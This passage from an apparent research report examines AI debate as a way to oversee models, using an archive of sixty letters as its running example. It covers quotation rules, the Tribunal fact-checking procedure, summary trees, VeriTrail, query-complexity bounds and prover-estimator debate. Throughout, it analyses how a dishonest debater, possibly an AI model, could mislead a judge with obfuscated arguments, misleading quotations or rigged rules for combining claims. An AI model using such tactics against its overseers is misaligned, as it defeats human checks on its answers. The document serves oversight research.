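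*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested the effect of persuasiveness by having models write up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters with the correct answer gained more from the extra skill. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as persuasiveness increased. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, over a wider range of tasks, though the gain was small.

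It would be risky to count on this gain when no quotation supports a claim. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the more persuasive debaters also used more and longer verified quotations. Skill at finding the best passage helps an honest debater much less when even that passage is weak, but a dishonest debater can still look for passages that almost support their claim.

### What judges are told about missing quotations

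The judge's instructions can make a lenient rule strict. In the experiments for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the instructions for the model debaters listed the judging criteria. Verified passages were "crucial", unverified passages and repeated arguments would lose points, and exposing an opponent's misleading passage would earn points. The instructions also told debaters to point out when the opponent's argument contained no direct passages.

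Most of this is sensible. For instance, giving credit for exposing a misleading passage helps against quotations whose meaning the rest of the text reverses. But the advice about missing passages puts an honest debater at a disadvantage when she claims that something is absent from the text. If she says that the letters contain no questions about the brother's children, she has nothing to quote, and her opponent has been told to point that out. The judge may then treat the missing quotation as a sign of lying, even though there would be nothing to quote if her claim were true.

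Judges do not always follow instructions about quotations. The model judges in Khan and colleagues' study sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite being told not to. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide, so an honest debater without any may be at a large disadvantage whatever the rules say.

All these figures come from debates in 2023 and 2024 with people or with models much weaker than today's. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 that Pavlíček and colleagues review mostly give every model the same information, and they mostly find that debate does no better than asking one model several times with the same amount of compute. They test debate as an aid to reasoning and provide little evidence about judges who cannot see the text. For hidden texts, the main caution still comes from the 2024 results. Debate beat both consultancy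 and answering without the article for all but the weakest judging model, but every judge did best when it read the article.

### Discarding whatever lacks a quotation

In the Tribunal, a fact-checking procedure, an auditing model reads quotations without knowing what they are supposed to prove. Pavlíček and colleagues tested it in November 2026 with a much stricter rule. Two models separately propose findings for or against a claim, and code drops any finding without a matching quotation.

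The auditor must also label the kind of inference, and code accepts only direct and numerical ones. The other labels include "indirect" and "missing support". Much of the evidence this report calls non-quotable would presumably get one of those two labels, so the code would exclude it even if the auditor found it convincing. If no finding passes, the Tribunal abstains.

The study used 300 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. For each claim, every procedure read the same packet of usually eight short passages, some about the claim and the others written for different claims. Because no procedure saw text that another did not, the experiment tests a strict rule of evidence rather than debate over a hidden text. In the table below, the small model has 9 billion parameters and the larger one 27 billion. A claim counts as decided unless the procedure reported only that the evidence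 was insufficient.

| Procedure | Right, of 300 | Decided | Right among decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge, one reading | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Small judge, vote of five readings | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Larger judge, one reading | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Tribunal, small model in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |
| Tribunal, larger model in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% |

Across six ways of assigning models to roles, the Tribunal alone was right on 153 to 164 claims. The verdicts it reached, which the study calls certificates, were correct 77% to 81% of the time. The Tribunal built from the small judge's model made 14 fewer wrong decisions than a single reading by that judge, but also 23 fewer right ones. The larger judge reached 81% without a quotation check by declining to decide more often. Most of the small gain in precision therefore seems to come from abstaining, and a designer could get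 it more easily by asking an ordinary judge to be more cautious.

The Tribunal does add a record of the quotations behind each verdict, but that record can be worthless even when every quotation is genuine. In one test, the researchers removed the relevant evidence for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One remaining passage, from an unrelated story, mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted that passage as refuting the claim, the small auditor agreed, and code issued a certificate.

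### Why the Tribunal abstained so often

The Tribunal abstained on 131 to 148 of the 300 claims, almost half. Some of these abstentions were correct. The fact-checkers had labelled 45 claims as lacking enough evidence, and the Tribunal with the small model in every role abstained on 34 of them. Another 45 claims had conflicting evidence, but the Tribunal's rules make that verdict nearly impossible to reach, and it appears on only 2 of the 958 certificates in the study.

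Most of the other abstentions arose at the audit. With the small model in every role, the proposers submitted 388 findings and code admitted 208. Of the 180 not admitted, the auditor found neither support nor refutation in 129 and judged 27 the opposite way from the proposer. It agreed with the proposer on the remaining 24, but one of the inference rules blocked them. Replacing the small auditor with the larger one, while keeping the same small proposers, reduced the number of admitted supporting findings from 106 to 68. When the larger model was the proposer, it sometimes offered no findings.

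Some of the blocked findings are ones any reader would accept. One claim was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the figures in the packet were 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. Three single judges refuted the claim, and both proposers and the auditor in the Tribunal with the larger model agreed. But a rule required claims to include the period of any numerical comparison, and this claim gave no date. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained.

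Pavlíček and colleagues did not label claims by whether a quotation could support them, so the number of abstentions caused by non-quotable evidence is unknown. Such abstentions were probably rare, since the packets averaged only about 2,460 characters and a proposer could have quoted most of one. On a novel or an archive, the same rules would presumably produce more abstentions, because the restriction on indirect inference would exclude much more of the relevant evidence.

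A companion study, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly how strict rules affect accuracy when the judge has the evidence in front of it. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 293 claims, and code then checked each verdict against several rules. One rule required the judge to have marked at least one passage as pointing the same way as its verdict. If a verdict failed any rule, the code replaced it with "not enough information". In the condition where evidence was easy to find, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 on 100 real-world claims and increased it from 149 to 150 on 193 claims based on Wikipedia.

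Most of the damage came from a rule for claims that report what somebody said. Words such as "declared" triggered an extra review, which withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. One of the claims, that 35% of revenue goes to states, triggered the review because the software mistook "states" for a verb.

Two other correct verdicts were lost because the support for the claim was spread across two passages. The judge marked each passage as partial support, and code overruled the verdict because neither passage had the required mark. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but a rule that looks for one sufficient passage will fail whenever support is spread across passages, even across just two. The remedy is to let the judge mark a set of passages as jointly sufficient and have code check the set.

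A rule's effect on accuracy also depends on the judge. When ten models judged the same passages under an earlier version of these rules, the effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of fifteen. The model that lost fifteen tended to report that the evidence covered too little of the claim, even when it had called the claim supported. Anyone adopting such a rule should save the judge's verdicts from before the rule applies and compare them with the final ones, as Pavlíček and colleagues did.

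### Rejecting, abstaining or admitting other evidence

How strict to be depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the judge's probability that a claim is true, given the admitted evidence. Let $A$ be the cost of accepting a false claim, $R$ the cost of rejecting a true one, and $U$ the cost of leaving a claim undecided. The expected costs are then $(1-p)A$ for accepting, $pR$ for rejecting and $U$ for abstaining. Abstaining is cheapest when

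$$\frac{U}{R} < p < 1 - \frac{U}{A}.$$

If $A = 10$, $R = 4$ and $U = 1$, the judge should accept a claim that is more than 90% likely to be true, reject one that is less than 25% likely, and abstain in between. The range for abstaining shrinks when leaving a claim undecided does more harm, such as when someone must act on the answer today. It vanishes once $U$ reaches $AR/(A+R)$, which is about 2.9 for these values of $A$ and $R$.

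A missing quotation can justify rejection, but only for some claims. Suppose the judge starts with $p$ at 50%. For a claim about an event in the plot, a competent debater might find a good quotation 90% of the time if the claim is true and a misleading one 10% of the time if it is false. If the debater offers none, $p$ falls to 10%, and the judge should reject the claim. For a claim about tone, the debater might find a convincing quotation only 20% of the time if the claim is true, and still 10% of the time if it is false. A missing quotation then lowers $p$ only to 47%, and the judge should abstain. Because a blanket rule of "no quotation, no credit" treats both claims the same way, the instructions to judges should say for which kinds of claim a missing quotation counts against the speaker.

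Abstaining discards correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Khan and colleagues report that ignoring human judgements below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy on those to 94%. Out of 100 questions, that avoids about 8 wrong answers and gives up about 27 right ones. Abstaining is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about four times as bad as an undecided question. It also requires a judge whose confidence tracks its accuracy. The human judges in those debates were, if anything, underconfident, but GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, and its confidence sometimes stayed above 98% even when swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict.

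When a strict rule leads to an abstention, a judge's verdict can be used instead. In the Tribunal study, Pavlíček and colleagues also let a certificate replace the small judge's verdict whenever a certificate was available, and kept the judge's verdict everywhere else. This raised the number of right answers from 186 to 195, although the certificates overturned seven correct verdicts. The vote of five got 196 right with about the same amount of computation, so the case for combining certificates with the judge depends on how useful the quotations are to whoever reviews the verdicts.

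The remaining option for claims left undecided for lack of a quotation is to admit another kind of evidence. With the losses assigned above, each undecided claim adds a loss of 1. Suppose the new evidence lets the judge decide half of these claims and takes no effort to use. If every decision were right, it would reduce the average loss by 0.5 per claim. But if one decision in ten accepted a false claim, those errors would add 0.5 per claim and cancel the reduction. Any reading or computation the evidence required would then make the result worse than leaving the claims undecided. So before admitting the evidence, a designer needs to estimate how often it misleads the judge, and should base the estimate on cases in which a dishonest debater was free to exploit it.

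## Breaking an overall impression into parts a judge can check

A debater who cannot quote a passage to show that the letters are cold can still explain what makes them cold. She can list the letters, mark each one as cold or not, and give her reasons each time. The judge doesn't have to trust the list, because the opponent has also read the letters and can pick the entry he doubts most. The judge then checks only that entry, and perhaps the letter it describes.

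### A deeper claim tree

Suppose a debater claims that most of the 60 letters are cold. She starts with the rule that connects this claim to its parts: it is true if at least 31 letters are cold. She then lists the letters in a table, marking 41 as cold and 19 as not cold. Software can check that the table has 60 rows and that the total is right, so she cannot leave out a warm letter or miscount.

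Each mark depends on four yes-or-no questions: whether the sister responds to her brother's news, whether she asks about his children, whether she writes anything affectionate, and whether she signs with more than an initial. Suppose both sides agreed beforehand that a letter is cold if at least three answers are no.

The opponent disputes letter 24, for which the debater has given exactly three noes. One is that the sister doesn't ask about the children, and the opponent answers it by quoting "I hope the little ones are over their coughs". The judge decides whether that counts as asking. If it does, only two noes remain and letter 24 is not cold. If the opponent had nothing to quote, the judge could read the whole letter, which is still far less reading than the 31 letters needed to prove the claim by quotation.

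Losing letter 24 only reduces the count from 41 to 40. To defeat the claim, the opponent must overturn eleven marks, so the judge might have to read eleven letters. A designer could instead make the debater lose if any mark is wrong. The judge would then read only one letter, but an honest debater could lose while defending a true claim because of one mistake.

Ought expected trees of depth 5 to handle more claims than trees of depth 2, and eventually claims about whole collections of books, but did not test this. Ought's rule is that every step must pass. This can already reject many true claims with five steps, and it would reject practically all true claims about the letters, which need 301 steps (240 answers, 60 marks and one count). If judges are right about each step 90% of the time, independently, a dispute that descends through only three steps comes out right 73% of the time. Deep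 trees are therefore practical only if someone chooses which branch to check, and the opponent has the best reason to choose well.

### A tree of summaries

A summary tree, in which each summary condenses the texts directly below it, can serve many claims, whereas the claim tree above serves only one. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, built such trees for whole novels. A model based on GPT-3 summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. During training, raters compared each summary only with the text directly below it, so they didn't have to read the book. Having them read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per rating.

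For the letters, a debater could write a 150-character note on each letter, a 300-character summary of every ten notes, and a 300-character summary of the whole archive. A dispute would go like this:

1. The judge reads the top summary and the six below it, 2,100 characters in all. The opponent says either that the top summary doesn't follow from the six, which the judge can decide at once, or that one of the six is wrong.
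2. If he picks the summary of letters 21 to 30, the judge reads the ten notes below it, another 1,500 characters. The opponent has the same choice again.
3. If he says the note on letter 24 is wrong, the judge compares it with the letter, which adds 1,500 characters.

The judge has then read 5,100 characters, less than 6% of the archive's length, and only the last 1,500 come from the archive itself.

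This works well for a claim about an event. Wu and colleagues point out that a person with the tree can trace a relatively isolated fact back to the original text. Tone is harder to trace. The note on letter 24 might read "Thanks him for the photograph, describes the garden, cannot visit at Easter", which is accurate but omits the coldness. If the other notes are similar, the top summary will describe a regular correspondence about house and garden, and an honest opponent will find no false statement to attack. Wu and colleagues expected this problem in novels, where love or resentment can build up through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary.

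The debater can prevent this by recording her answers to the four questions in every note, but then she has to reread all sixty letters with this claim in mind. A summary tree made for another purpose is poor evidence about tone, and the fact that it doesn't mention coldness is hardly evidence of warmth.

Summaries can also change the tone. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models tested, including GPT-3.5-turbo, changed the framing of the source in 14.5% to 16% of their summaries of interviews and product reviews. A small model, Phi-3-mini, did so in 34.5%. Today's models may do better, but the results suggest that the models tested played down positive sentiment in reviews. A tree with that bias would make warm letters look cooler, and the effect could repeat at every level.

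One partial remedy is to keep passages from the source beside each summary as the tree is built. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried this on long court documents and novels, because repeated merging can amplify statements that the source doesn't support. Their summaries were generally more faithful with the passages than without them. The best method overall kept both the summaries and the passages, and used software to choose the key sentences. In a debate, the passages would let the judge check some statements without going further down the tree. They would help less with coldness, because there may be no key sentence that shows it.

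### Tracing a claim back to the text with VeriTrail

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) automates the descent from a summary to its sources. It takes a finished summary and every intermediate text that went into it, and splits the summary into claims. For each claim, a language model reads the texts one level down and selects the sentences that bear on it. The model returns sentence numbers, and code discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model cannot invent a sentence. The model then decides whether the selected sentences support the claim.

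If it does, the search moves down to the sources of the texts that supplied the evidence. If it doesn't, the search moves to the sources of everything examined in that round, in case the model missed something. The search ends when it runs out of texts to examine, or after a set number of failures in a row.

The test used 734 claims from summaries of 22 novels and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The main baseline was a standard method that retrieves the 15 passages most similar to a claim and judges the claim from them. GPT-4o made the judgments in every row below.

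| Method | Novels: supported claims accepted | Novels: unsupported claims rejected | News: supported claims accepted | News: unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one failure | 82.8% | 86.5% | 76.2% | 89.8% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three | 96.4% | 70.8% | 96.7% | 55.9% |
| Retrieval of similar passages | 83.3% | 69.8% | 90.5% | 57.5% |

The number of failures allowed sets how strict VeriTrail is. With three failures allowed, it rejects few supported claims but accepts almost half of the unsupported ones about the news. It cost $1.20 per claim on the novels and $2.12 on the news, not much less than the $1.65 and $2.41 estimated for human annotators. Cheaper models brought the cost down to about ten cents per claim.

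It is less clear that going through the summaries made the verdicts more accurate. On part of the data, Metropolitansky and Larson tested a version that still went through the summaries but selected sentences by similarity search instead of having the model choose them. On the news, this version did better than plain retrieval of 15 passages, but on the novels it did better on one overall measure and worse on another. Most of VeriTrail's advantage on novels therefore seems to come from having a model choose the evidence.

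The descent is more useful for locating errors. For the unsupported claims it caught in the novels, VeriTrail traced about 20% of the errors to the lowest layer of summaries, 47% to the middle layer and 32% to the final summary. These are its own estimates, from about 24 claims per version of the method, but they suggest that an opponent should look closely at where summaries are merged.

VeriTrail also failed on a claim with non-quotable evidence, that the novel *Weyward* tells the interconnected stories of three women. The claim is true, but the connections are subtle and scattered, and the model judged that the evidence didn't show them. Metropolitansky and Larson think a single round of choosing sentences is unlikely to find them all. Their test had no dishonest debater. The errors came from ordinary summarising, and someone who wrote the notes to mislead would presumably make the errors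 harder to find.

### How few bits the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect so much from letting the opponent choose. It considers a yes-or-no question $f$ about a text of $n$ bits. The debaters know the text and may write as much as they like. The judge follows a fixed procedure, reading bits from the text or the debaters' messages, and may use each bit to decide where to look next. The debate query complexity of the question, $DQC(f)$, is the smallest number of bits the judge can read in a debate of this kind that still guarantees a debater with the right answer can win.

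Some questions depend on every bit of the text, which means that for each position there is some text where changing that bit alone changes the answer. For these questions,

$$DQC(f) \ge \log_2 n.$$

This follows from counting the places the judge could look. The first look goes to a fixed place, the second to either of two places, depending on the first bit, and the third to any of four. With $\ell$ looks, the procedure can reach at most $2^\ell - 1$ places. It must be able to reach all $n$ bits of the text, because changing a bit it could never reach could not change the verdict. So $2^\ell$ must be greater than $n$. At 8 bits per character, the letters contain 720,000 bits, so the judge needs at least 20 looks.

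The upper bound is more surprising. If a computation of $s$ steps answers the question, and each step combines two bits in a known way, then

$$DQC(f) \le \log_2 s + 3.$$

For a computation of $2^{30}$ steps, slightly over a billion, the judge needs at most 33 bits.

Suppose Alice argues for "no" and Bob for "yes". Alice writes out the result of every step. Bob then points to one step that doesn't follow from its two inputs, or to the final result if Alice's record ends in "yes". Naming one of $2^{30}$ steps takes 30 bits. The judge reads those bits and three more, one for Alice's result at that step and one for each of its two inputs, and checks whether the result follows. The judge reads 33 bits in total.

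If the true answer is "yes" but Alice's record ends in "no", at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps starting from the real text would end in "yes". Bob can point to the first wrong step. If the true answer is "no", Alice can write a record with no wrong steps for Bob to point to. The judge never has to check whether a step's inputs are correct, because a wrong input comes from a mistake at an earlier step, which Bob could have pointed to instead.

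This also lets debaters settle Kovařík and Carey's odd-or-even question, which they could not do by revealing features alone. If one debater may also record whether the running count is odd or even after each feature, the opponent can point to a single wrong update. With $2^{20}$ features, the judge needs at most 23 bits.

The measure counts only what the judge reads. It leaves out the debaters' work, and in the larger example Alice writes over a billion results that Bob has to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also write that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is the minimum for a question that depends on every bit. The upper bound rises with the length of the computation, reaching 43 bits for $2^{40}$ steps.

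A one-bit answer can also take a judge a long time to give. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains how this kind of theory applies to people. The computation stands for a plan in ordinary language, and each query to the judge's opinion stands for a question put to a human. For the letters, one query might be "does letter 24 ask about the children?" The judge may have to read 1,500 characters to answer yes or no.

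### No agreed rule for "the letters are cold"

The proof assumes that everyone knows in advance how each step combines its inputs. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, make the same assumption about claims in ordinary language. In their protocol, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the opponent picks one to pursue. All parties must agree at the start on a simple rule for combining the subclaims, and the rule must give the right answer to the claim whenever the answers to the subclaims are right. In their example, a claim in social science counts as true if most published papers in the area are correct and support it.

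"Most of the letters are cold" has a rule of this kind for its top step, but "the letters are cold" does not. It could mean that most of them are cold, that a few are so cold that the rest hardly matter, or that they get colder until the last is barely civil. Counting the cold letters would settle only the first reading, just as Koref and colleagues could not classify court decisions by counting arguments alone.

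When there is no agreed rule, the debater will propose one, and she can hide an unjustified inference in it. Suppose that in another archive of 60 letters, 38 have at least two of the four signs of coldness and 24 have at least three. A debater who has seen these totals can make "most are cold" true by requiring two signs or false by requiring three. Every mark she makes will be correct, so an opponent who is only allowed to dispute marks will lose on each letter he picks. Correct marks can also support a wrong conclusion if the sister writes this way to everyone she loves, because the criteria are then wrong for her, even though 41 letters may meet them. In Ought's example of the film banned in China, the flaw was also in the step from the subclaims to the main claim.

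The opponent therefore needs to be able to attack the rule as well as the parts. He can do this without quoting the text, by describing letters that would satisfy the rule but that any sensible reader would call warm. It is also safer to settle the rule before anyone counts, and to test it on other letters whose tone several readers have already judged.

Li and colleagues allow the procedure to reject any way of splitting a claim that people cannot easily verify, and the debater who proposed it then loses at once. This prevents hidden leaps in reasoning, but it also means an honest debater loses when their true claim has no simple rule. For the letters, it seems better to accept the narrower claim that 41 of the 60 show at least three of the four signs, and leave undecided whether the letters are cold.

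### Finding the error and judging it

The proof also assumes that Bob can find a wrong step if there is one. This is reasonable with sixty letters, because an opponent can read all 90,000 characters and check every mark. It is doubtful when the record is long or the reasoning is difficult. Li and colleagues note that finding a flawed subclaim may take far more computation than writing it did. A debater can then make an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with reasonable effort. Their protocol avoids the search by having the opponent choose a subclaim at random, with suitable weights. This works poorly if a few errors among many parts can change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need as few queries as the theory predicts.

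Finally, the judge must be right about the step in dispute. In the proof, that means comparing three bits with a table, but deciding whether a letter is cold takes judgment, and splitting a question into smaller ones doesn't always make it easier. The annotators of the Czech court decisions agreed less about some kinds of argument than about whole decisions. Their agreement was 0.65 for whole decisions, about 0.2 for appeals to practical consequences, and, for arguments from the wording of a statute, 0.54 in one part of the data and 0.28 in the other. Agreement on whole decisions and on kinds of argument was measured with different statistics, so the comparison is rough. Koref and colleagues say that most of the disagreements were reasonable, and that better definitions and more examples helped only modestly.

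A judge can also misread a part when they see it without the rest of the text. Wu and colleagues describe a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but their model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A judge who reads only letter 24 could similarly mistake a family joke for an insult.

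Adding judges helps with careless mistakes. If five judges are each independently right 90% of the time, their majority is right 99% of the time. But they will probably all misread the joke, because they lack the same context. Either debater should therefore be allowed to show the judge a second letter, such as the one in which the joke began, even though this may double the amount the judge has to read.

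## Claims that rest on many weak signs

An opponent who can read all sixty letters can point to a wrong mark and ask the judge to check it. In a larger archive, or where each judgement is harder, the opponent may know that a claim is false without knowing which part of its support is wrong.

### A false total that nobody can pin down

Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem around 2020, in physics debates between people, and used a counting example to explain it. In a version with invented numbers, an archive has 1,024 boxes, and exactly 20,000 of its letters mention money. Both debaters know the total, but only from an old index that the judge has no reason to trust. They can count these letters exactly in one box but have to estimate for anything larger.

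The dishonest debater claims the total is 20,008. To support this, she divides the boxes into two halves and estimates 10,040 letters for one and 9,950 for the other. Her estimates add up to 18 less than her total, so she adds 9 to each and claims 10,049 and 9,959. The true figures are 10,045 and 9,955, so each of her claims is 4 too high. Her opponent can't detect this, because his own estimate for half the archive can easily be off by 30. He has to choose which half to challenge without any reason to prefer one over the other.

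She splits that half in the same way, and now each part is about 2 too high. After another split, each is about 1 too high. From then on, the surplus letter has to go into one part or the other, and the opponent has an even chance of picking the part whose figure is correct. After ten splits they reach a single box, which the judge counts. If her estimates were good, about 8 of the 1,024 boxes would have a wrong figure, so his guesses lead to one of them less than 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge finds that her figure is right, and she wins.

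This is an obfuscated argument, since neither debater can find its flaw. Li and colleagues credit Beth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, with pointing out the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which one of many subclaims is false, neither debater knows which, and the opponent can only guess.

Even with only two subclaims, an opponent may know that one is false without being able to tell which. Suppose the false claim is that the sister had forgiven her brother by 1910, and one affectionate letter has no date. The debater says that she wrote it after their quarrel, and that if she did, she had forgiven him. The opponent knows from the other letters that she hadn't, so one of the subclaims must be false, but which one depends on the missing date.

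He can only say that something in the argument is wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a true claim that rests on many uncertain parts, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart. Cross-examination makes a debater commit to one meaning, but that doesn't help with the archive, because her figures were definite from the start.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

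*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the opponent an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is, and can also say how they are connected, for instance that exactly one is false. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They then split that subclaim, and continue until they reach one that the judge can decide. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if it is in the direction she named, and loses if it is in the other direction. In the earlier rounds, she is also rewarded for correctly predicting the direction of a mismatch between the probability Bob gave a claim and the probabilities he gives its parts.

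Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice says that one of these probabilities is too low, the subclaim will be true nine times in ten, and she gains 0.1 each time. The tenth time it is false and she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. Bob can therefore answer the argument without knowing which subclaim is false. In the archive example, he would give the figure for each box a probability of about 99%.

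However, Bob can use the same reply against a true argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the main claim needs every one of them, he can deny the main claim outright, assign each subclaim a probability of 0.9, and be wrong by only 0.1 on whichever one Alice picks. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that Bob cannot reject as a whole while staying nearly right about every part.

The stability condition makes this exact. Start from the correct answers to the subclaims, and let someone change them at random, in any combination, so that each answer has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being changed. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

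$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

When ten subclaims must all hold, $\rho$ is 10. But $\rho$ is 4 for the claim "most of the letters are cold" when 40 of the 60 are cold, because Bob has to deny 10 of those 40 to overturn it and so must be off by at least 1/4 on some letter. The stakes also rise by a factor of $\rho$ in each round, so an honest Alice eventually wins back more than she lost to Bob's earlier lies.

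An earlier version of the proof defined stability through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem had an error. The July 2026 revision uses the definition above. It proves that an honest Alice can secure a positive reward if her argument is stable and she knows the answers to all its parts. It also proves that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's reward, even when her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw.

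The guarantee for Bob holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be misled on a particular one. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so in training he would have to adapt several times for each change she makes. The bound on his effort also grows as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in one split. This factor is about 260,000 with six subclaims but has 55 digits with sixty, so the proof is no practical help when Bob faces sixty letters at once. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody can run the procedure it uses to construct him, because every step needs the true answers.

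Training might not find such a Bob, and the first attempt didn't. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models as prover and estimator on QuALITY, the set of questions about long texts used in the earlier debate experiments. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50% even though it had access to the passage. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support.

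Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training, and they think scale alone doesn't explain it. The evidence for that is weak. Their models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, the debates were shallow, and the estimator learned directly from labels that other models supplied, which isn't how the protocol rewards Bob. They also didn't test for obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that the method depends on sensible splits and honest odds, so a designer should check both before relying on the incentives.

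### How many of the signs are independent?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If a true claim has no stable argument, Alice can't win with it, but that doesn't make it easier to win with a false claim. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect the protocol to return no answer in such cases, and add that the protocol would be of little use if these cases were common.

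Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. Replying under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that the difficulty had always been to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and that rejecting both doesn't solve the original examples. She also noted that the condition rules out a lot, including any proof in which every step has to be right. Her objection seems fair, but for a judge of texts, the condition mostly rules out claims that rest on a long chain of inferences. Many claims about tone or frequency have a looser structure and can still hold despite a few mistakes.

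According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They leave open whether a judge can tell that the pieces are independent, which matters a great deal for weak signs. Suppose each of ten signs is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the sister dislikes her brother as if she doesn't. If the signs are independent, together they favour dislike by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and a judge who started at a 50% probability of dislike should end at 98%. If all ten come from a single cause, they count as one sign, and the judge should end at 60%.

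An opponent who can't refute any of the signs can still suggest a common cause and show how it would produce several of them. In the letters, a short signature, no news and no questions could all come from writing in a hurry, and the opponent might quote a line about the post leaving in ten minutes. The judge should then count the affected signs as one and check whether the evidence still supports the claim.

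### Refusing an argument that a few mistakes would overturn

Li and colleagues remove the need for odds by having Bob draw a subclaim at random. Alice first labels every subclaim true or false. If Bob can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the labels, she loses at once. Otherwise he disputes the subclaim he draws, and the debate continues in this way until the judge decides a single subclaim.

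The measure of sensitivity, $\rho$, is called fractional block sensitivity and is the same quantity as in the stability condition. To calculate it, we give each part a weight, so that any set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is $\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob draws a part with probability proportional to its weight in that smallest sum, he hits a wrong label with probability at least $1/\rho$.

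If Alice labels 40 letters cold, it takes 10 mistakes to bring the number down to 30. Each of the 40 gets a weight of 1/10, and the sum is 4. The other 20 letters get no weight, because a mistake there could only add to the number of cold letters. Weights can also be unequal. Suppose the claim is that most of the letters are cold and that the sister's will leaves her brother nothing. One mistake about the will would overturn this claim, so the will gets a weight of 1 and the sum rises to 5. Bob should draw the will one time in five and one of the 40 letters the rest of the time. He then finds the lie at least one time in five, whether it is about the will or about ten letters.

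With $d$ levels of splitting, a lie in the main claim survives each step down with probability at least $1/\rho$, so a single debate exposes it at least $\rho^{-d}$ of the time. Bob needs about $\rho^d$ debates to have a good chance of catching it, and more to be nearly certain. If $\rho$ is 4 and there are five levels, $\rho^d$ is 1,024, and about 3,070 debates would catch the lie 95% of the time. That is far fewer than the almost 778 million parts at the bottom of a five-level tree in which each part splits into sixty.

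Adding another level is not always worthwhile. Under the rule from the previous section, a letter is cold if at least three of four answers are no. If Alice gives exactly three noes for a letter that isn't cold, at least one of them is wrong, and the sensitivity of that step is 3. Going down to the answers reduces Bob's chance of catching the lie in one debate from 1/4 to 1/12, so he needs 35 debates rather than 11 to catch it 95% of the time. The judge reads a whole letter in either case, so it is better to stop at the letters unless judges can't agree on whether a letter is cold without the four questions.

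Both debaters get a stronger guarantee than in prover-estimator debate. If Alice is right, knows the answers to her subclaims and can keep the sensitivity within the limit, she wins whatever Bob does. If she is wrong, Bob catches her at the stated rate, regardless of her strategy. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and neither debater has to guess the other's strategy. It assumes that the judge always answers correctly about the last part.

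Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking it questions. To reach the right conclusion at least 90% of the time, the opponent and the judge together need at least $0.8\rho^d$ answers. This is because, however they spread their questions over the parts, at most a small share will go to some set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion. The bound is compatible with the much smaller numbers in the theory of debate query complexity, because that theory counts only what the judge reads and not the opponent's work in finding the error.

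An opponent who has read all sixty letters has already done the work that the bound measures. He can point directly to a false label, and a designer should let him. Refusing sensitive arguments is meant for cases where the opponent can't read the whole archive or can't make the judgements reliably himself.

### Drawing from the sixty letters

Suppose the debater labels 40 letters cold when at most 30 are. At least 10 of her labels are false, so a letter drawn at random from the 40 has at least a 1/4 chance of being mislabeled. The chance that ten independent draws all miss the mislabeled letters is at most about 6%, or about 3.5% if the software never draws the same letter twice.

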